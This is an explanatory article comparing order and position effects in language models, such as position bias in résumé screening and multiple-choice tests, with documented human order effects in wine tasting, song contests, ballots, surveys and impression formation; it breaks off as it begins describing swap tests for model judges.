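# Order effects in language models and in human choice: where they differ and how researchers tell

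## What an order effect is, and when one counts as the machine's own

An order effect is a change in a choice or judgment that comes only from the sequence or position in which the options, questions or facts appear. Suppose an employer asks a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to choose between two applicants for a nursing post. The prompt gives Ana's résumé and then Ben's, and the model picks Ana. The employer swaps the two résumés and changes nothing else, and the model picks Ben, who now comes first.

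Tests of real models show the same pattern. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave each of 22 leading models a job description and two CVs from the matching profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more suitable. Rozado found that most of the models substantially favored the candidate listed first in the prompt.

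Models can also favor the option that comes second. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built 210 résumés for 14 jobs by adding and removing qualifications, so that they knew which résumé in a pair was stronger. All four models they tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, which may go slightly too far, since the models could also declare a tie.

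People show order effects too, and psychologists have studied them for decades. But some researchers, including Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) in *Fragile Preferences*, hold that certain order effects in models have no counterpart in people. "No counterpart" can mean at least four things, and whether such a claim is right depends on which one is meant.

### Kinds of order effect

A primacy bias is a tendency to favour the first option, and a recency bias is a tendency to favour the last. With three or more options there can also be a centrality bias, a tendency to favour the middle. Yin and colleagues define a model as having a primacy bias if there is some set of options from which it picks whichever comes first more often than chance when every order appears equally often. That means more than half the time with two options and more than a third with three. By this definition, the same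 model can have a primacy bias on one set of options and a recency bias on another.

Options are often labeled with letters or numbers. A tendency to pick "A" regardless of which option it labels is called label bias. It is easy to mistake for primacy because A usually comes first.

It also matters whether the options appear together or one after another. A recruiter comparing two résumés can reread the first after reading the second, but a recruiter who interviews five people in a day has to compare the fifth with a memory of the first. A prompt that contains both résumés is like the first case, because both texts remain available while the model produces its answer. A conversation that introduces one candidate per turn is more like the interviews, but only partly, because the earlier turns normally stay in the model's input word for word.

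Finally, some questions have a right answer and some do not. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, studied the kind that do. They took a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, put the correct answer in position A for every question, then in B, C and D, and compared the scores. Their measure is the gap between the best position and the worst:

gap = highest accuracy at any position − lowest accuracy at any position

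The gap was 56.9 percentage points for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, when it answered directly after five worked examples. For GPT-5.2, it was 2.2 points. Because the labels stayed in alphabetical order, the gap combines the effect of an option's position with the effect of its label. "Thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, showed almost no bias, though on the multiple-choice test the evidence comes from only two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with.

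Large models still show order effects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears in both of these 2026 studies. On the multiple-choice test, its accuracy varied by between 1.5 and 8.1 points with the position of the right answer, depending on the style of prompt. On pairs of résumés, it picked the stronger candidate 45% more often when that candidate came second. The two figures measure different things, but the effect appears larger when the model compares two long documents than when it answers an exam question. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether models can tell a sound machine-learning study from an altered version with a flaw in it, found the same inconsistency in models as recent as Opus 4.6. They often picked the sound study in one order but not in the other.

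### How a model arrives at a choice

A language model receives a prompt containing two résumés and a question as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses that sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares this to rolling an enormous die on which more likely words have more sides.

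Order can affect a model's choice because "Ana's résumé, then Ben's" and "Ben's résumé, then Ana's" are different sequences, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that they lead to the same probabilities. An ideal chooser would make the same choice in either order. A model has to learn to do this in training, and may learn it for some tasks but not others.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T its probability becomes

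p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of q^(1/T) over all tokens)

where q stands for each token's probability at temperature 1. Low temperatures exaggerate whatever lead the likeliest token has. At temperature 0, by convention, the program just takes the likeliest token. Even then the output can vary a little from call to call, which is why Roy and colleagues, who worked at temperature 0, still queried their models 20 times per résumé.

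The effect on an order experiment is large. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model names Ana 60% of the time when her résumé comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second, and that it never names anyone but Ana or Ben. The formula gives:

| Temperature | Picks Ana when she is first | Picks Ana when she is second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 69% | 40% | 29 points |
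| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The model is the same in every row. At temperature 0 its choices seem to depend only on the order, while at temperature 1 the order appears to have a moderate effect. A crowd of people who split 60–40 in one order and 45–55 in the other would match the top row exactly and look very different from the bottom one. People have no temperature setting, as Yin and colleagues point out, so anyone who says that an order effect is bigger in models than in people has to state the model's temperature.

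### Four standards

A bias in a model could count as distinct from anything in people by any of these standards:

1. No human study reports it.
2. People who get the same task do not show it.
3. People show it, but with a different size, a different sign or different moderators (conditions that strengthen, weaken or reverse it).
4. It has a different cause in the model than in people.

Standard 1 is the easiest to apply and the weakest, because it concerns only what has been published. Psychologists have not run most of the experiments they could, so a missing report may mean only that nobody looked for the effect, or that the person who says there is no report missed it.

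The experiment that Standard 2 requires must be large enough to detect an effect in people if there is one. If forty volunteers show no significant bias, people may have no bias, or they may have a fair-sized one that the experiment was too small to detect.

Standard 3 is a matter of degree, and whether an effect meets it can depend on the measure chosen. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave models a task that psychologists had earlier given people. The task described a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. It asked how likely the man was to be the doctor, then asked again after stating that he (or she) had just performed surgery. Other questions, placed either first or last, asked how many doctors and nurses perform surgery at all. Their placement changed the later estimates of both people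 and models. The effect size was .33 for people, .54 for GPT-4o and .74 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a scale where .50 counts as large.

The models' effect is about twice as large as people's on this scale, but the scale measures only how often an answer from one order outranks an answer from the other, not by how much. When the questions about surgery came first, all 210 of Claude's estimates were exactly 100%. When they came last, the median was 95%. A five-point shift produces a very high score if nearly every answer shifts, and people's answers are never that uniform. A more interesting difference is that in both models the effect of order depended consistently on whether the man or the woman had performed the surgery, while in people it did not.

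People can also show a larger order effect than models. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and models chose songs from a list in random order. People favoured the early places far more than most of the models, whose choices were spread almost evenly. Under Standard 3, this counts as a difference, though nobody would call it a new failure of machines.

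Standard 4 concerns causes, and one mistake in applying it is to count hardware as a cause. Language models run on computer chips and people run on neurons, so every model bias would pass and the standard would exclude nothing. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue similarly that if the definition of an ability includes its physical implementation, machines lack that ability as a matter of logic and no experiment could show otherwise. They recommend comparing the procedures that the two systems follow instead of their hardware, and the same advice suits biases.

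The other difficulty is that a model's bias can come from people. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), traces models' cognitive biases to the human writing they learn from, the architecture of the network, and the later training in which human raters reward the answers they like. Of these, only the architecture involves no human writing or ratings. If a model picked up an order effect from human text, the mechanism that produces it differs from the one in people, but it would be odd to call the effect the machine's own.

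The same bias can pass some of these standards and fail others. In an invented example, a model chooses among three hotel rooms, listed in all six possible orders, and picks the middle room on the list 70% of the time. A researcher finds no study reporting a similar result in people, so the bias passes standard 1. The researcher then shows the same lists to 600 people, who pick the middle room 50% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The bias therefore fails standard 2, because people have it too, but passes standard 3, because it is larger in the model. Publishing this result would make the bias fail standard 1 as well. When the researcher reads the lists aloud instead, the effect in people disappears, because it came from their eyes resting on the centre of the screen. The model doesn't look at a screen, so its bias must have a different cause, and it passes standard 4.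 Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the bias is "unique to machines", because they are applying different standards.

### What makes a comparison fair

Standards 2 and 3 depend on testing people and machines side by side. Most research on how such comparisons go wrong concerns vision and grammar, but its arguments also apply to order effects.

The central distinction is between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is how it behaves on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Infants drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall and drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. The difference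 in behaviour between infants and adults doesn't reflect a difference in what they know about falling. Firestone asks for "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for the constraints on each side, and offers three guidelines.

- **Limit the machine like a human.** Researchers can make tiny alterations to a photograph of a cat that cause a vision system to label it a dog, while people notice nothing. When the alterations had to work on systems that saw through a simulated retina, they began to look doglike to people too, at least at a glance.
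- **Limit the human like a machine.** Some vision systems label patterns of visual noise as, say, a crossword puzzle. People would never volunteer that answer. Made to choose from the machine's own list of labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** People recognise an object in a small fragment of a picture until the fragment shrinks past some critical size, and then fail abruptly. Machines declined gradually on the same fragments, but those were fragments that suited people. On fragments chosen to suit machines, they failed abruptly as well.

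Some differences remain even after a fair test. Nine vision networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone could not explain this by human limits, the choice of labels or a badly fitted task, and concluded that the difference was deep. Ruling out such explanations gives researchers better evidence that a difference between people and machines is real.

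An order experiment can break each of these guidelines without anyone noticing. The model may have to name a winner while people are allowed to say they have no preference. People may see each pair once, while the model sees it a thousand times at temperature 0. People nearly always have time to think, but many experiments make the model answer with its first token. In tests by Li and colleagues, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the gap between positions from 12.1 points to 2.7 for Qwen3-235B, while GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6. A study that let people deliberate but made Qwen answer at once would attribute most of those 12 points to a difference between machines and people, when much of it came from giving the model no chance to reason first.

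A model that changes its answer with the order may still be able to tell which option is better, so the distinction between competence and performance can apply to an order effect even though a bias is not an ability. *Tampered ML* has evidence of this. When a model picked the sound study in only one of the two orders, its explanation for that choice usually identified the actual flaw in the other study (in 92% of cases for Opus 4.6 and about 76% for the weaker Haiku 4.5). In those cases the model had found the flaw rather than guessed, yet it chose the flawed study when the order was reversed. The distinction doesn't help an applicant whose résumé came in the wrong place, but it matters for describing what kind of failure this is.

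Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers judge models with two biases. The first, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model's failure on a test always shows a missing competence, when something incidental to the test may have caused it. Their best example concerns sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. An early comparison found that people handled these better than models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model has not really solved a problem if it solved it differently from how a human would.

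Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin from the human case, but they object to treating human ways as conditions that any mind must meet. An obvious reply is that no other standard is available, because humans are the only undisputed case of thinking in language and models learn from human writing. For order effects, this reply has more force than they allow, because testing whether an effect is "distinct from people" requires comparing it with people. Their objection then requires only that the comparison be with actual people under matching conditions.

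Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated picture of human thought, drawn from introspection and common sense. This can easily happen with order effects. Most people feel sure that they would choose the same candidate whichever résumé they read first, so a model that switches seems alien. The model should instead be compared with what people actually do when the order of the résumés is swapped.

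The arguments above concern differences between models and people, but Schröder and colleagues warn against reading too much into similarities. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of moral scenarios correlated at .95 with people's, and some researchers took this as a sign that models could stand in for human participants. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the scenarios and altered the meaning of each by changing a word or two. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.9 to −3.82.

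Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings of the original and altered versions correlated at .54, while GPT-4o-mini's correlated at .99. The models agreed with people almost perfectly on the original wording but much less on the new wording. Schröder and colleagues attribute this to models extending what they have learned to similar strings of tokens, even though similar strings can differ completely in meaning.

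The result has limits. The four models were far from the strongest of 2026, and for two of them, Llama-3.1 70b and a version of it trained on ten million human responses from psychology experiments, the correlations (.80 and .83) did not differ significantly from the human one after correction for multiple tests. The experiment also varied wording, not order. But the same reasoning applies to order effects. A model that reproduces a famous human order effect on the famous materials may be repeating a pattern from its training text, and could behave quite differently with other options. Researchers can learn more about whether a model shares a human order effect by testing it on options that nobody has written about than by repeating a textbook experiment that was probably in its training text.

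## Order and position effects documented in people

Order effects in people vary in both direction and size. The same person may prefer the first of two wines, take cereal from the middle of a shelf and give a telephone interviewer the last answer on the list. Order swayed more than a third of the choices in one experiment, while researchers could not detect any effect in some elections. Anyone asking whether a model's bias has a human counterpart therefore has to decide which human task makes a fair comparison.

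Researchers report these sizes in two main ways. Suppose that a share p₁ of people choose an option when it comes first of two, and a share p₂ choose it when it comes second. Political scientists usually give the difference, p₁ − p₂. Psychologists often give the first-choice share, the share of all choices that go to whichever option comes first. If equal numbers of people see each order, then

first-choice share = 50% + (p₁ − p₂) ÷ 2

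A first-choice share of 60% thus equals a difference of 20 points, and a difference of 3 points equals a first-choice share of only 51.5%.

### Choosing among things met one at a time

In 2009, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues' *Order in Choice* tested order effects with identical options, so any preference among them had to come from the order. The participants were 142 students and local residents in Ontario. Each person tasted two, three, four or five small glasses of wine, with about 25 seconds for each, and then named a favourite. They expected different wines made from one variety of grape, but each person got the same wine in every glass.

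About 70% of the 32 people who tasted two glasses preferred the first. Because the group was so small, the true share could be anywhere from just over 50% to just over 80%. The first glass also beat the second and third in every longer sequence. In sequences of four and five, the last glass did better than the ones just before it.

Mantonakis and colleagues then divided the tasters by their scores on a questionnaire about wine. Those who knew less favoured only the first glass, while those who knew more also leaned towards the last in sets of four and five. About 30% of the knowledgeable tasters chose the last glass, compared with the 25% and 20% expected by chance. The evidence for this second preference is much weaker. The knowledgeable groups had 19 and 21 members, so 30% is about six people in each, where chance would give four or five. The researchers tested whether choices were spread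 evenly over all the positions, but not whether the last glass was chosen more often than chance or whether the two kinds of taster differed.

Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that tasters compare each new wine with their current favourite, and that knowledgeable tasters keep doing so for longer. Canic and Pachur (2014) simulated this process in *Serial-position effects in preference construction* and found that the last option's advantage shrinks when the options differ in quality. The advantage may therefore be strongest when the wines are identical.

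People choosing among identical goods sometimes favour a later position over the first. In a study that Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett published in 1978, shoppers inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most.

People may also favor the first option more when they have little time to think. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) offered bubble gum to 207 people at a Boston train station. An experimenter put two similar pieces on a clipboard, one after the other, and varied which brand came first and on which side it lay. People who had to grab a piece within about a second took the first one 62% of the time, compared with 51% for people who could think about it. Carney and Banaji conclude that the preference for firsts is automatic and that deliberate thought can override it.

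The gum experiment supports only part of that claim. People in a hurry clearly favoured the first piece, but it is uncertain whether thinking removed the preference. The first piece was chosen by 62% of the hurried group and 51% of the unhurried group. The reported test implies that these groups had 113 and 94 people, and with groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

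In another experiment, Carney and Banaji tested whether coming first helps even an unattractive option, or only makes good options look better and bad ones worse. They showed 31 people photographs of two men convicted of the same violent crimes and had them judge which deserved parole. On an Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort each face together with favourable or unfavourable words, participants linked the first man more readily with parole. When asked directly, they showed no significant preference, although their average answers also favoured him.

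The pattern was the same when 123 people met pairs of salespeople and pairs of teams. The first of each pair had an advantage in reaction times (a correlation of .38) but no significant advantage in stated preferences. A model that names a candidate is stating a preference, so the comparable human result is the lack of a significant effect in stated preferences, not the effect in reaction times.

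### Scores in contests

When judges score a series of performances, later performers usually score higher. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that scores in the Eurovision Song Contest rose with a song's place in the running order. They rose whether juries scored all the songs at the end or scored each song straight after hearing it, although only the first procedure makes juries rely on memory. Scores also rose with running order in the World and European figure skating contests, where judges give scores after each performance.

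The skating result held up in a larger dataset. Skaters draw lots for their place in the first round, and those who drew late places got better scores. A good first-round score earns a later place in the second round, where the same skaters also did better, so a late first-round draw can help a skater in both rounds.

The Eurovision figures reported in *The Telegraph* are weaker evidence of an order effect than they look. Dean, in *Important Eurovision research*, quotes the newspaper as reporting that between 1957 and 2003 the last performer had a 13% chance of winning and the first performer 6%. There were only 47 contests in that period, so if the percentages are simple counts of winners, they represent about six wins for the last performer and three for the first. The field also grew from 10 songs to 26, so an average place had a 4% to 10% chance of winning, and performing first may have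 done no harm.

Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, estimated the effect of singing order from 576 results of New Wave, an international contest for young pop singers. A draw sets the order, and each judge holds up a score right after the performance. The correlation between singing later and ranking higher was .19. In a field of 16, singing last instead of first improved a singer's rank by almost three places. But order explained only about 3.5% of the variation in ranks, and the correlation fell to .15 without the 2013 results, which showed a suspiciously strong order effect.

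In the Eurovision finals of 2009 to 2012, the same analysis gave a correlation of .21 for the public vote and .14 for the professional juries. The jury correlation was not significant at the 5% level, and neither was the difference between the two correlations, so these results are not good evidence that experts resist the effect better than the public.

A contest also differs from a wine tasting in that the contestants know the order. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya point out that later singers may watch the earlier ones and try harder. Some of the apparent bias could then come from better singing, even when the order is drawn at random.

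Results from other singing contests are broadly similar. *Last shall be first* (Page and Page, 2010) studied 1,522 results from the *Idol* television series, and Canic and Pachur summarise its finding as an advantage for late performers and a smaller one for the first. *How people vote in contests* confirms the advantage of going later on *Immortal Songs 2*, a Korean programme that assigns the order at random and has many judges.

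Baking is an exception. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, examined the part of *The Great British Bake Off* in which the judges taste and rank dishes without knowing who made them. The judges favoured the first dish, as the wine tasters in Ontario had favoured the first glass. This may not be because tasting favours the first and listening favours the last, since the contests also differ in other ways. For instance, the bakers have finished before the judging starts, so none of them can respond to an earlier dish. *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* raises another possibility, that judges avoid extreme scores early in a series, which would hurt good performers who go first and help bad ones.

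### Names on a ballot

Elections supply the largest samples, because some American states vary the order of candidates from one district to the next. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, analysed 118 races from 1992 in Ohio's three largest counties. For each race, officials listed the candidates alphabetically in the first precinct, then moved the top name to the bottom in each successive precinct. This rotation let Miller and Krosnick compare a candidate's share of the vote in precincts where the name came first with the share elsewhere.

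Earlier evidence was poor. Miller and Krosnick counted 24 previous studies, most of which compared candidates at different positions on alphabetical lists and so could not separate an effect of order from a liking for certain names. Only two had a sound design and proper tests, and neither found an effect.

In Ohio, 57 of the 118 races (48%) showed a statistically significant order effect. Nearly all the significant effects in two-candidate races favoured the name listed first, by an average of 2.74 percentage points and at most by 5.04. This average exaggerates the typical effect because it leaves out races whose effects were too small to be significant. Three quarters of those non-significant races also favoured the first name, by an average of 1.14 points. Even an effect of 2.74 points gives the first name a share of only 51.4%.

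In races with three or more candidates, 80% of the significant effects favoured names listed early. Four candidates did best at either end of the list, and four did best in the middle.

The effects were larger in races that had little press coverage, no incumbent or no party labels on the ballot, and in counties whose voters knew less about politics. In the presidential race, order made no significant difference to the vote for Bush, Clinton or Perot in any of the three counties.

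#### The dispute over famous candidates

Whether order moves votes between well-known candidates remains contested. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, studied California, where officials shake capsules containing the letters of the alphabet and draw them out one by one. The resulting alphabet sets the order of names in the first of 80 districts, and each following district moves the top name to the bottom. Ho and Imai pooled 473 candidates from elections between 1978 and 2002 and estimated what a candidate gained from coming first instead of anywhere else:

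| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 points | 1.89 points |
| Republicans | −0.06 points | 2.16 points |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 points | 3.44 points |

In general elections, the margins of error for the two major parties are consistent with an average gain of at most about one point. Minor parties gained between 0.2 and 0.6 points, which is a lot for parties with so few votes.

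These results conflict with an earlier estimate by Krosnick, Miller and Tichy that George W. Bush gained about 9.5 points in California in 2000 from being first on the ballot instead of last. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* repeats this estimate as "almost 10 percentage points", so researchers could easily use it as the human benchmark for a model.

Bush's vote in California is a poor basis for estimating the effect of ballot order. The state makes only one draw for all its districts, and with seven candidates each order reached only 11 or 12 of the 80 districts. Ho and Imai show that the districts that listed Bush first happened to be more Republican. The share of voters registered as Republicans, recorded before the election, fell with Bush's place on the ballot in almost the same way as his vote. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other places combined, Bush's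 gain from being listed first shrank to about one point and was no longer significant.

In *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (2021), MacInnis, Miller and colleagues replied that Ho and Imai's data contained errors and that their analysis did not adjust for party registration. They cite a later analysis of California that corrected the errors and made the adjustment, and found that 93% of 402 candidates received more votes when they came first. This is good evidence that an effect exists but little evidence of its size, because the average gain could be well under a percentage point even if nearly every candidate gained.

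Ballot order effects should be harder to find in New Hampshire, because its voters are unusually engaged and its general-election ballots group candidates into party columns. In primaries there, 90% of 51 estimates showed an advantage for being listed first, and the significant ones averaged 2.8 percentage points. In general elections, 67% of 33 estimates showed the same advantage. In the 2016 presidential race, Donald Trump gained 1.7 points from being listed first, which was barely significant, and Hillary Clinton gained 1.5, which narrowly missed significance.

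Miller and Krosnick also worked on the study by MacInnis and colleagues, so it is not independent of the earlier work. Both received pay from the campaign committees of New Hampshire politicians, and an expert report based on the primaries went to the state's Supreme Court in a case about ballot order. This doesn't make the estimates wrong, but it does mean that the best evidence for an effect on famous candidates comes largely from one group of researchers.

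The effect did not appear in two Colorado counties that also used party columns. In 1984, only 12 of 22 candidates there did better when they were listed first, about what chance would give.

#### Primaries and local offices

Researchers disagree much less about races in which voters have no party label to go by. MacInnis and colleagues report that every candidate in the 2014 Texas primaries did better when listed first, by 5.3 points on average. In *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, Koppell and Steen found an advantage for being listed first in 71 of 79 contests in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary. In seven of those contests, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin.

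The biggest study of ballot order, *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025), covers more than 29,000 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021. Candidates at the top of the ballot received 33% of the vote on average and the others 22.9%. Most of this gap arises because first-placed candidates are more often in small races, where the average share is bigger, rather than from bias. In a two-candidate race, half the candidates are listed first and the vote splits two ways, while in a six-candidate race only one in six is listed first and the vote splits six ways. After adjusting for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues put the gain from being listed first at 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

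That small gain in votes raised the chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points, because many local races are close. The effect was largest for low-profile offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member, and was not significant for mayors. Non-white candidates gained 1.9 points from being listed first, and white candidates gained 1.2. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant estimate a larger effect on outcomes. According to Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, they estimate that the first candidate won only because of being listed first in one local election in ten, mostly at the expense of candidates in the middle of the ballot.

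Ballot design can also affect how much candidates gain from being listed first. In Ohio's 2004 presidential election, both major candidates gained about four points from being listed first among voters who used touch screens, more than among those who used paper or punch cards.

The effect among wine tasters, 70% of whom preferred the first glass, may be larger than these only because the tasters had no prior preference. Most voters have one that the ballot order won't change. If 7% of voters chose like the wine tasters and the rest ignored the order, the first name would gain nearly 3 points, about what Miller and Krosnick found in their significant races. Comparing a model with the electorate is therefore not very informative unless the model also starts with preferences of about the same strength.

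### Lists, shelves, menus and tests

Ranked lists such as search results are harder to study than ballots. People click the top links most, but a search engine puts the links it rates best at the top, so the clicks reflect both quality and position. Researchers can separate the two by randomizing the order. The song-choice experiment described earlier did this, and people still favoured songs listed early.

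Position effects differ between displays. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel and a doctoral student found that people who guess on a multiple-choice test tend to pick answers in the middle. Shoppers choosing from a supermarket shelf do the same. Bar-Hillel expected this pattern on menus too, but diners slightly favoured the items at the beginning and end. The Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice* summarises a 2015 article in which Bar-Hillel argues that these results only seem to conflict, because the tasks differ in two respects.

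One factor in which position has an advantage is whether people have to read the options. Someone can take in a shelf of cereal at a glance, and the middle is easy to reach and seems to represent the whole display. A menu is also all on view at once, but diners read it line by line, so they remember the beginning and the end best, as they would with a sequence.

The other is whether the choice involves a partner, an opponent or no one else. Two people who have to pick the same option without talking will look for one that stands out, which is usually the first. In a multiple-choice test, the examiner is more like an opponent. The test-taker assumes that the examiner has hidden the right answer, and avoids the ends of the list because they are too conspicuous.

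| | Without another person | With a partner | Against an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people favour** | Middle if they need not read the options, ends if they must | A conspicuous place, often the first | Middle |
| **Example** | Cereal shelf; menu | Two people trying to pick the same option | Multiple-choice test |

The scheme fits many findings, but Bar-Hillel built it after seeing them, so the fit is not an independent test. Some results fit less well. Voters read a ballot line by line, like a menu, yet they favour the top much more than the bottom. Miller and Krosnick cite studies from 1927 and 1950 in which students favoured early answers on multiple-choice tests rather than middle ones. The Association for Psychological Science notes that other factors can overturn the general pattern in each kind of task.

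### Reading a survey question and hearing it

In surveys, the order effect can reverse depending on whether people read the options or hear them. Suppose a pollster asks whether jobs, crime, schools or health care matters most. The order favours "jobs", the first option, on paper and "health care", the last, over the telephone. Miller and Krosnick describe dozens of experiments in which people could see the options, and nearly all found a bias towards the early ones. For options that people hear, Miller and Krosnick report an "overwhelming trend" towards the last.

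The usual explanation is that people tend to look for reasons to choose an option instead of reasons to reject it. A reader starts with "jobs" and can take as long as needed to think of reasons in favour of it. By the fourth option, "health care", the reader is more tired and already has several thoughts in mind, so it gets less attention and fewer reasons. A reader who doesn't care much may stop at the first acceptable answer, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

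When an interviewer reads a list aloud, the listener can't set the pace. If the options are "jobs", "crime", "schools" and "health care", the listener hears "crime" before having thought much about "jobs". The interviewer pauses for an answer after "health care", so that option gets the most thought and is also the easiest to remember. The same habit of looking for reasons in favour of an option then helps those at the end of the list instead of those at the beginning.

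Miller and Krosnick predict that readers too will favour the last option if they can think only of reasons against every candidate, because the first candidate gets the most thought and so collects the most objections. Such reversals were rare in Ohio, where only two of the significant effects in two-candidate races favoured the second name, by 0.93 and 1.96 points.

People can show a position bias even when they know nothing about the options. In a 1954 experiment, the experimenter claimed to be imagining a series of questions and asked people to guess which of the listed answers was correct. People tended to pick the first answers on the list, even though they had no question to reason about.

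A survey experiment therefore has to match the format as well as the wording. If one group reads the options and another hears them, researchers could find opposite biases in the two groups and mistake either one for the human norm. Changing the order of whole questions can also change people's answers, but that is a separate effect from changing the order of options within one question.

### Judgments built from evidence

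Order matters when people form a single judgment from several pieces of information, as well as when they choose among options. In a 1946 experiment, the psychologist Solomon Asch read out six traits of an imaginary person. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse. The group that heard the good traits first formed a more favourable impression. Mantonakis and colleagues report that early information usually counts for more when people learn about one person piece by piece.

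Asch's participants heard the words, yet the early ones influenced their impressions more than the later ones. Listeners' tendency to favour the last item therefore applies to picking one option from a list, but not to every spoken task. A listener forming a single impression can use the early traits to interpret the later ones. For example, "critical" may sound like a virtue in someone already known to be intelligent, but a fault in someone known to be envious.

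The effect of order is less consistent for arguments. Carney and Banaji note that the first argument people hear on a complex topic is often more persuasive, but they also say that a delay between the two sides favours the one heard last.

Order can even affect deduction, although the order of the premises doesn't affect whether an argument is valid. From the premises "If there is a circle, there is a triangle" and "There is no triangle", it follows that there is no circle, but many people fail to see this. In experiments, they draw the conclusion more often when "There is no triangle" comes first. They already have the relevant fact in mind when they read the rule. Unlike a choice between two wines, this task has a right answer, so order affects how well people reason as well as what they prefer.

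Order and position effects have no single typical size, because researchers measure them on rating scales, as probabilities or as rates of correct answers. In the hospital task described earlier, the effect size for people was .33.

### Typical sizes

The table gives effect sizes in the units the researchers used. "Points" are the percentage points of the vote that a candidate gains from being listed first.

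| Effect | Setting | Direction | Size | Known or likely moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice after sampling | Identical wines, Mantonakis and colleagues | First; perhaps also last in sets of four or five | First-choice share about 70% in pairs | Number of options; knowledge of wine |
| Quick choice between two goods | Bubble gum, Carney and Banaji | First | First-choice share 62% in a hurry, 51% with time to think | Possibly time to think |
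| Scores in a series | Song contests, Antipov and Pokryshevskaya | Later performers do better | Correlation of .14 to .21 | Possibly the quality of the performance |
| Ballot order, major parties in general elections | California, Ho and Imai; New Hampshire, MacInnis and colleagues | First, if any | About 0 in California; up to 1.7 points for president in New Hampshire | Press coverage; incumbents; party labels |
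| Ballot order, primaries | California, Ho and Imai; Texas, in the review by MacInnis and colleagues | First | About 2 points for major parties in California; 5.3 in Texas | Press coverage; incumbents |
| Ballot order, local offices | California, Freeder and colleagues | First | 1.3 to 1.5 points; chance of winning up by 4.7 to 5.8 points | Profile of the office; ethnicity of the candidate |
| Options on display | Shelves, menus and tests, Association for Psychological Science | Middle on shelves and tests; both ends on menus | Small on menus | Whether people must read the options; whether they face a partner or an opponent |
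| Survey answers in writing | Experiments cited by Miller and Krosnick | First | Direction nearly always the same | Whether people think of reasons for or against |
| Survey answers read aloud | Experiments cited by Miller and Krosnick | Last | Direction nearly always the same | Pace of the interviewer |
| Impression of one person | Lists of traits, Asch | Early traits count for more | No common scale | Whether early traits change the meaning of later ones |

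## Measuring an order effect in a model

Someone who has just chosen between two glasses of wine can't choose again as if for the first time, so most of the human experiments described above gave each order to different people. A model carries nothing over between separate prompts, so a researcher can give it the same pair in both orders and see whether its choice changes. This makes order effects easier to measure in models than in people, but it also means the usual figure for models, the flip rate, has no equivalent in most of the human research.

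### The swap test

Much of the evidence comes from models that act as judges. Developers use them to pick the better of two answers, summaries or stories, because human judges are slow and expensive. In a swap test, the researcher shows the model each pair twice, once in each order, and records whether it picks the first or the second item each time.

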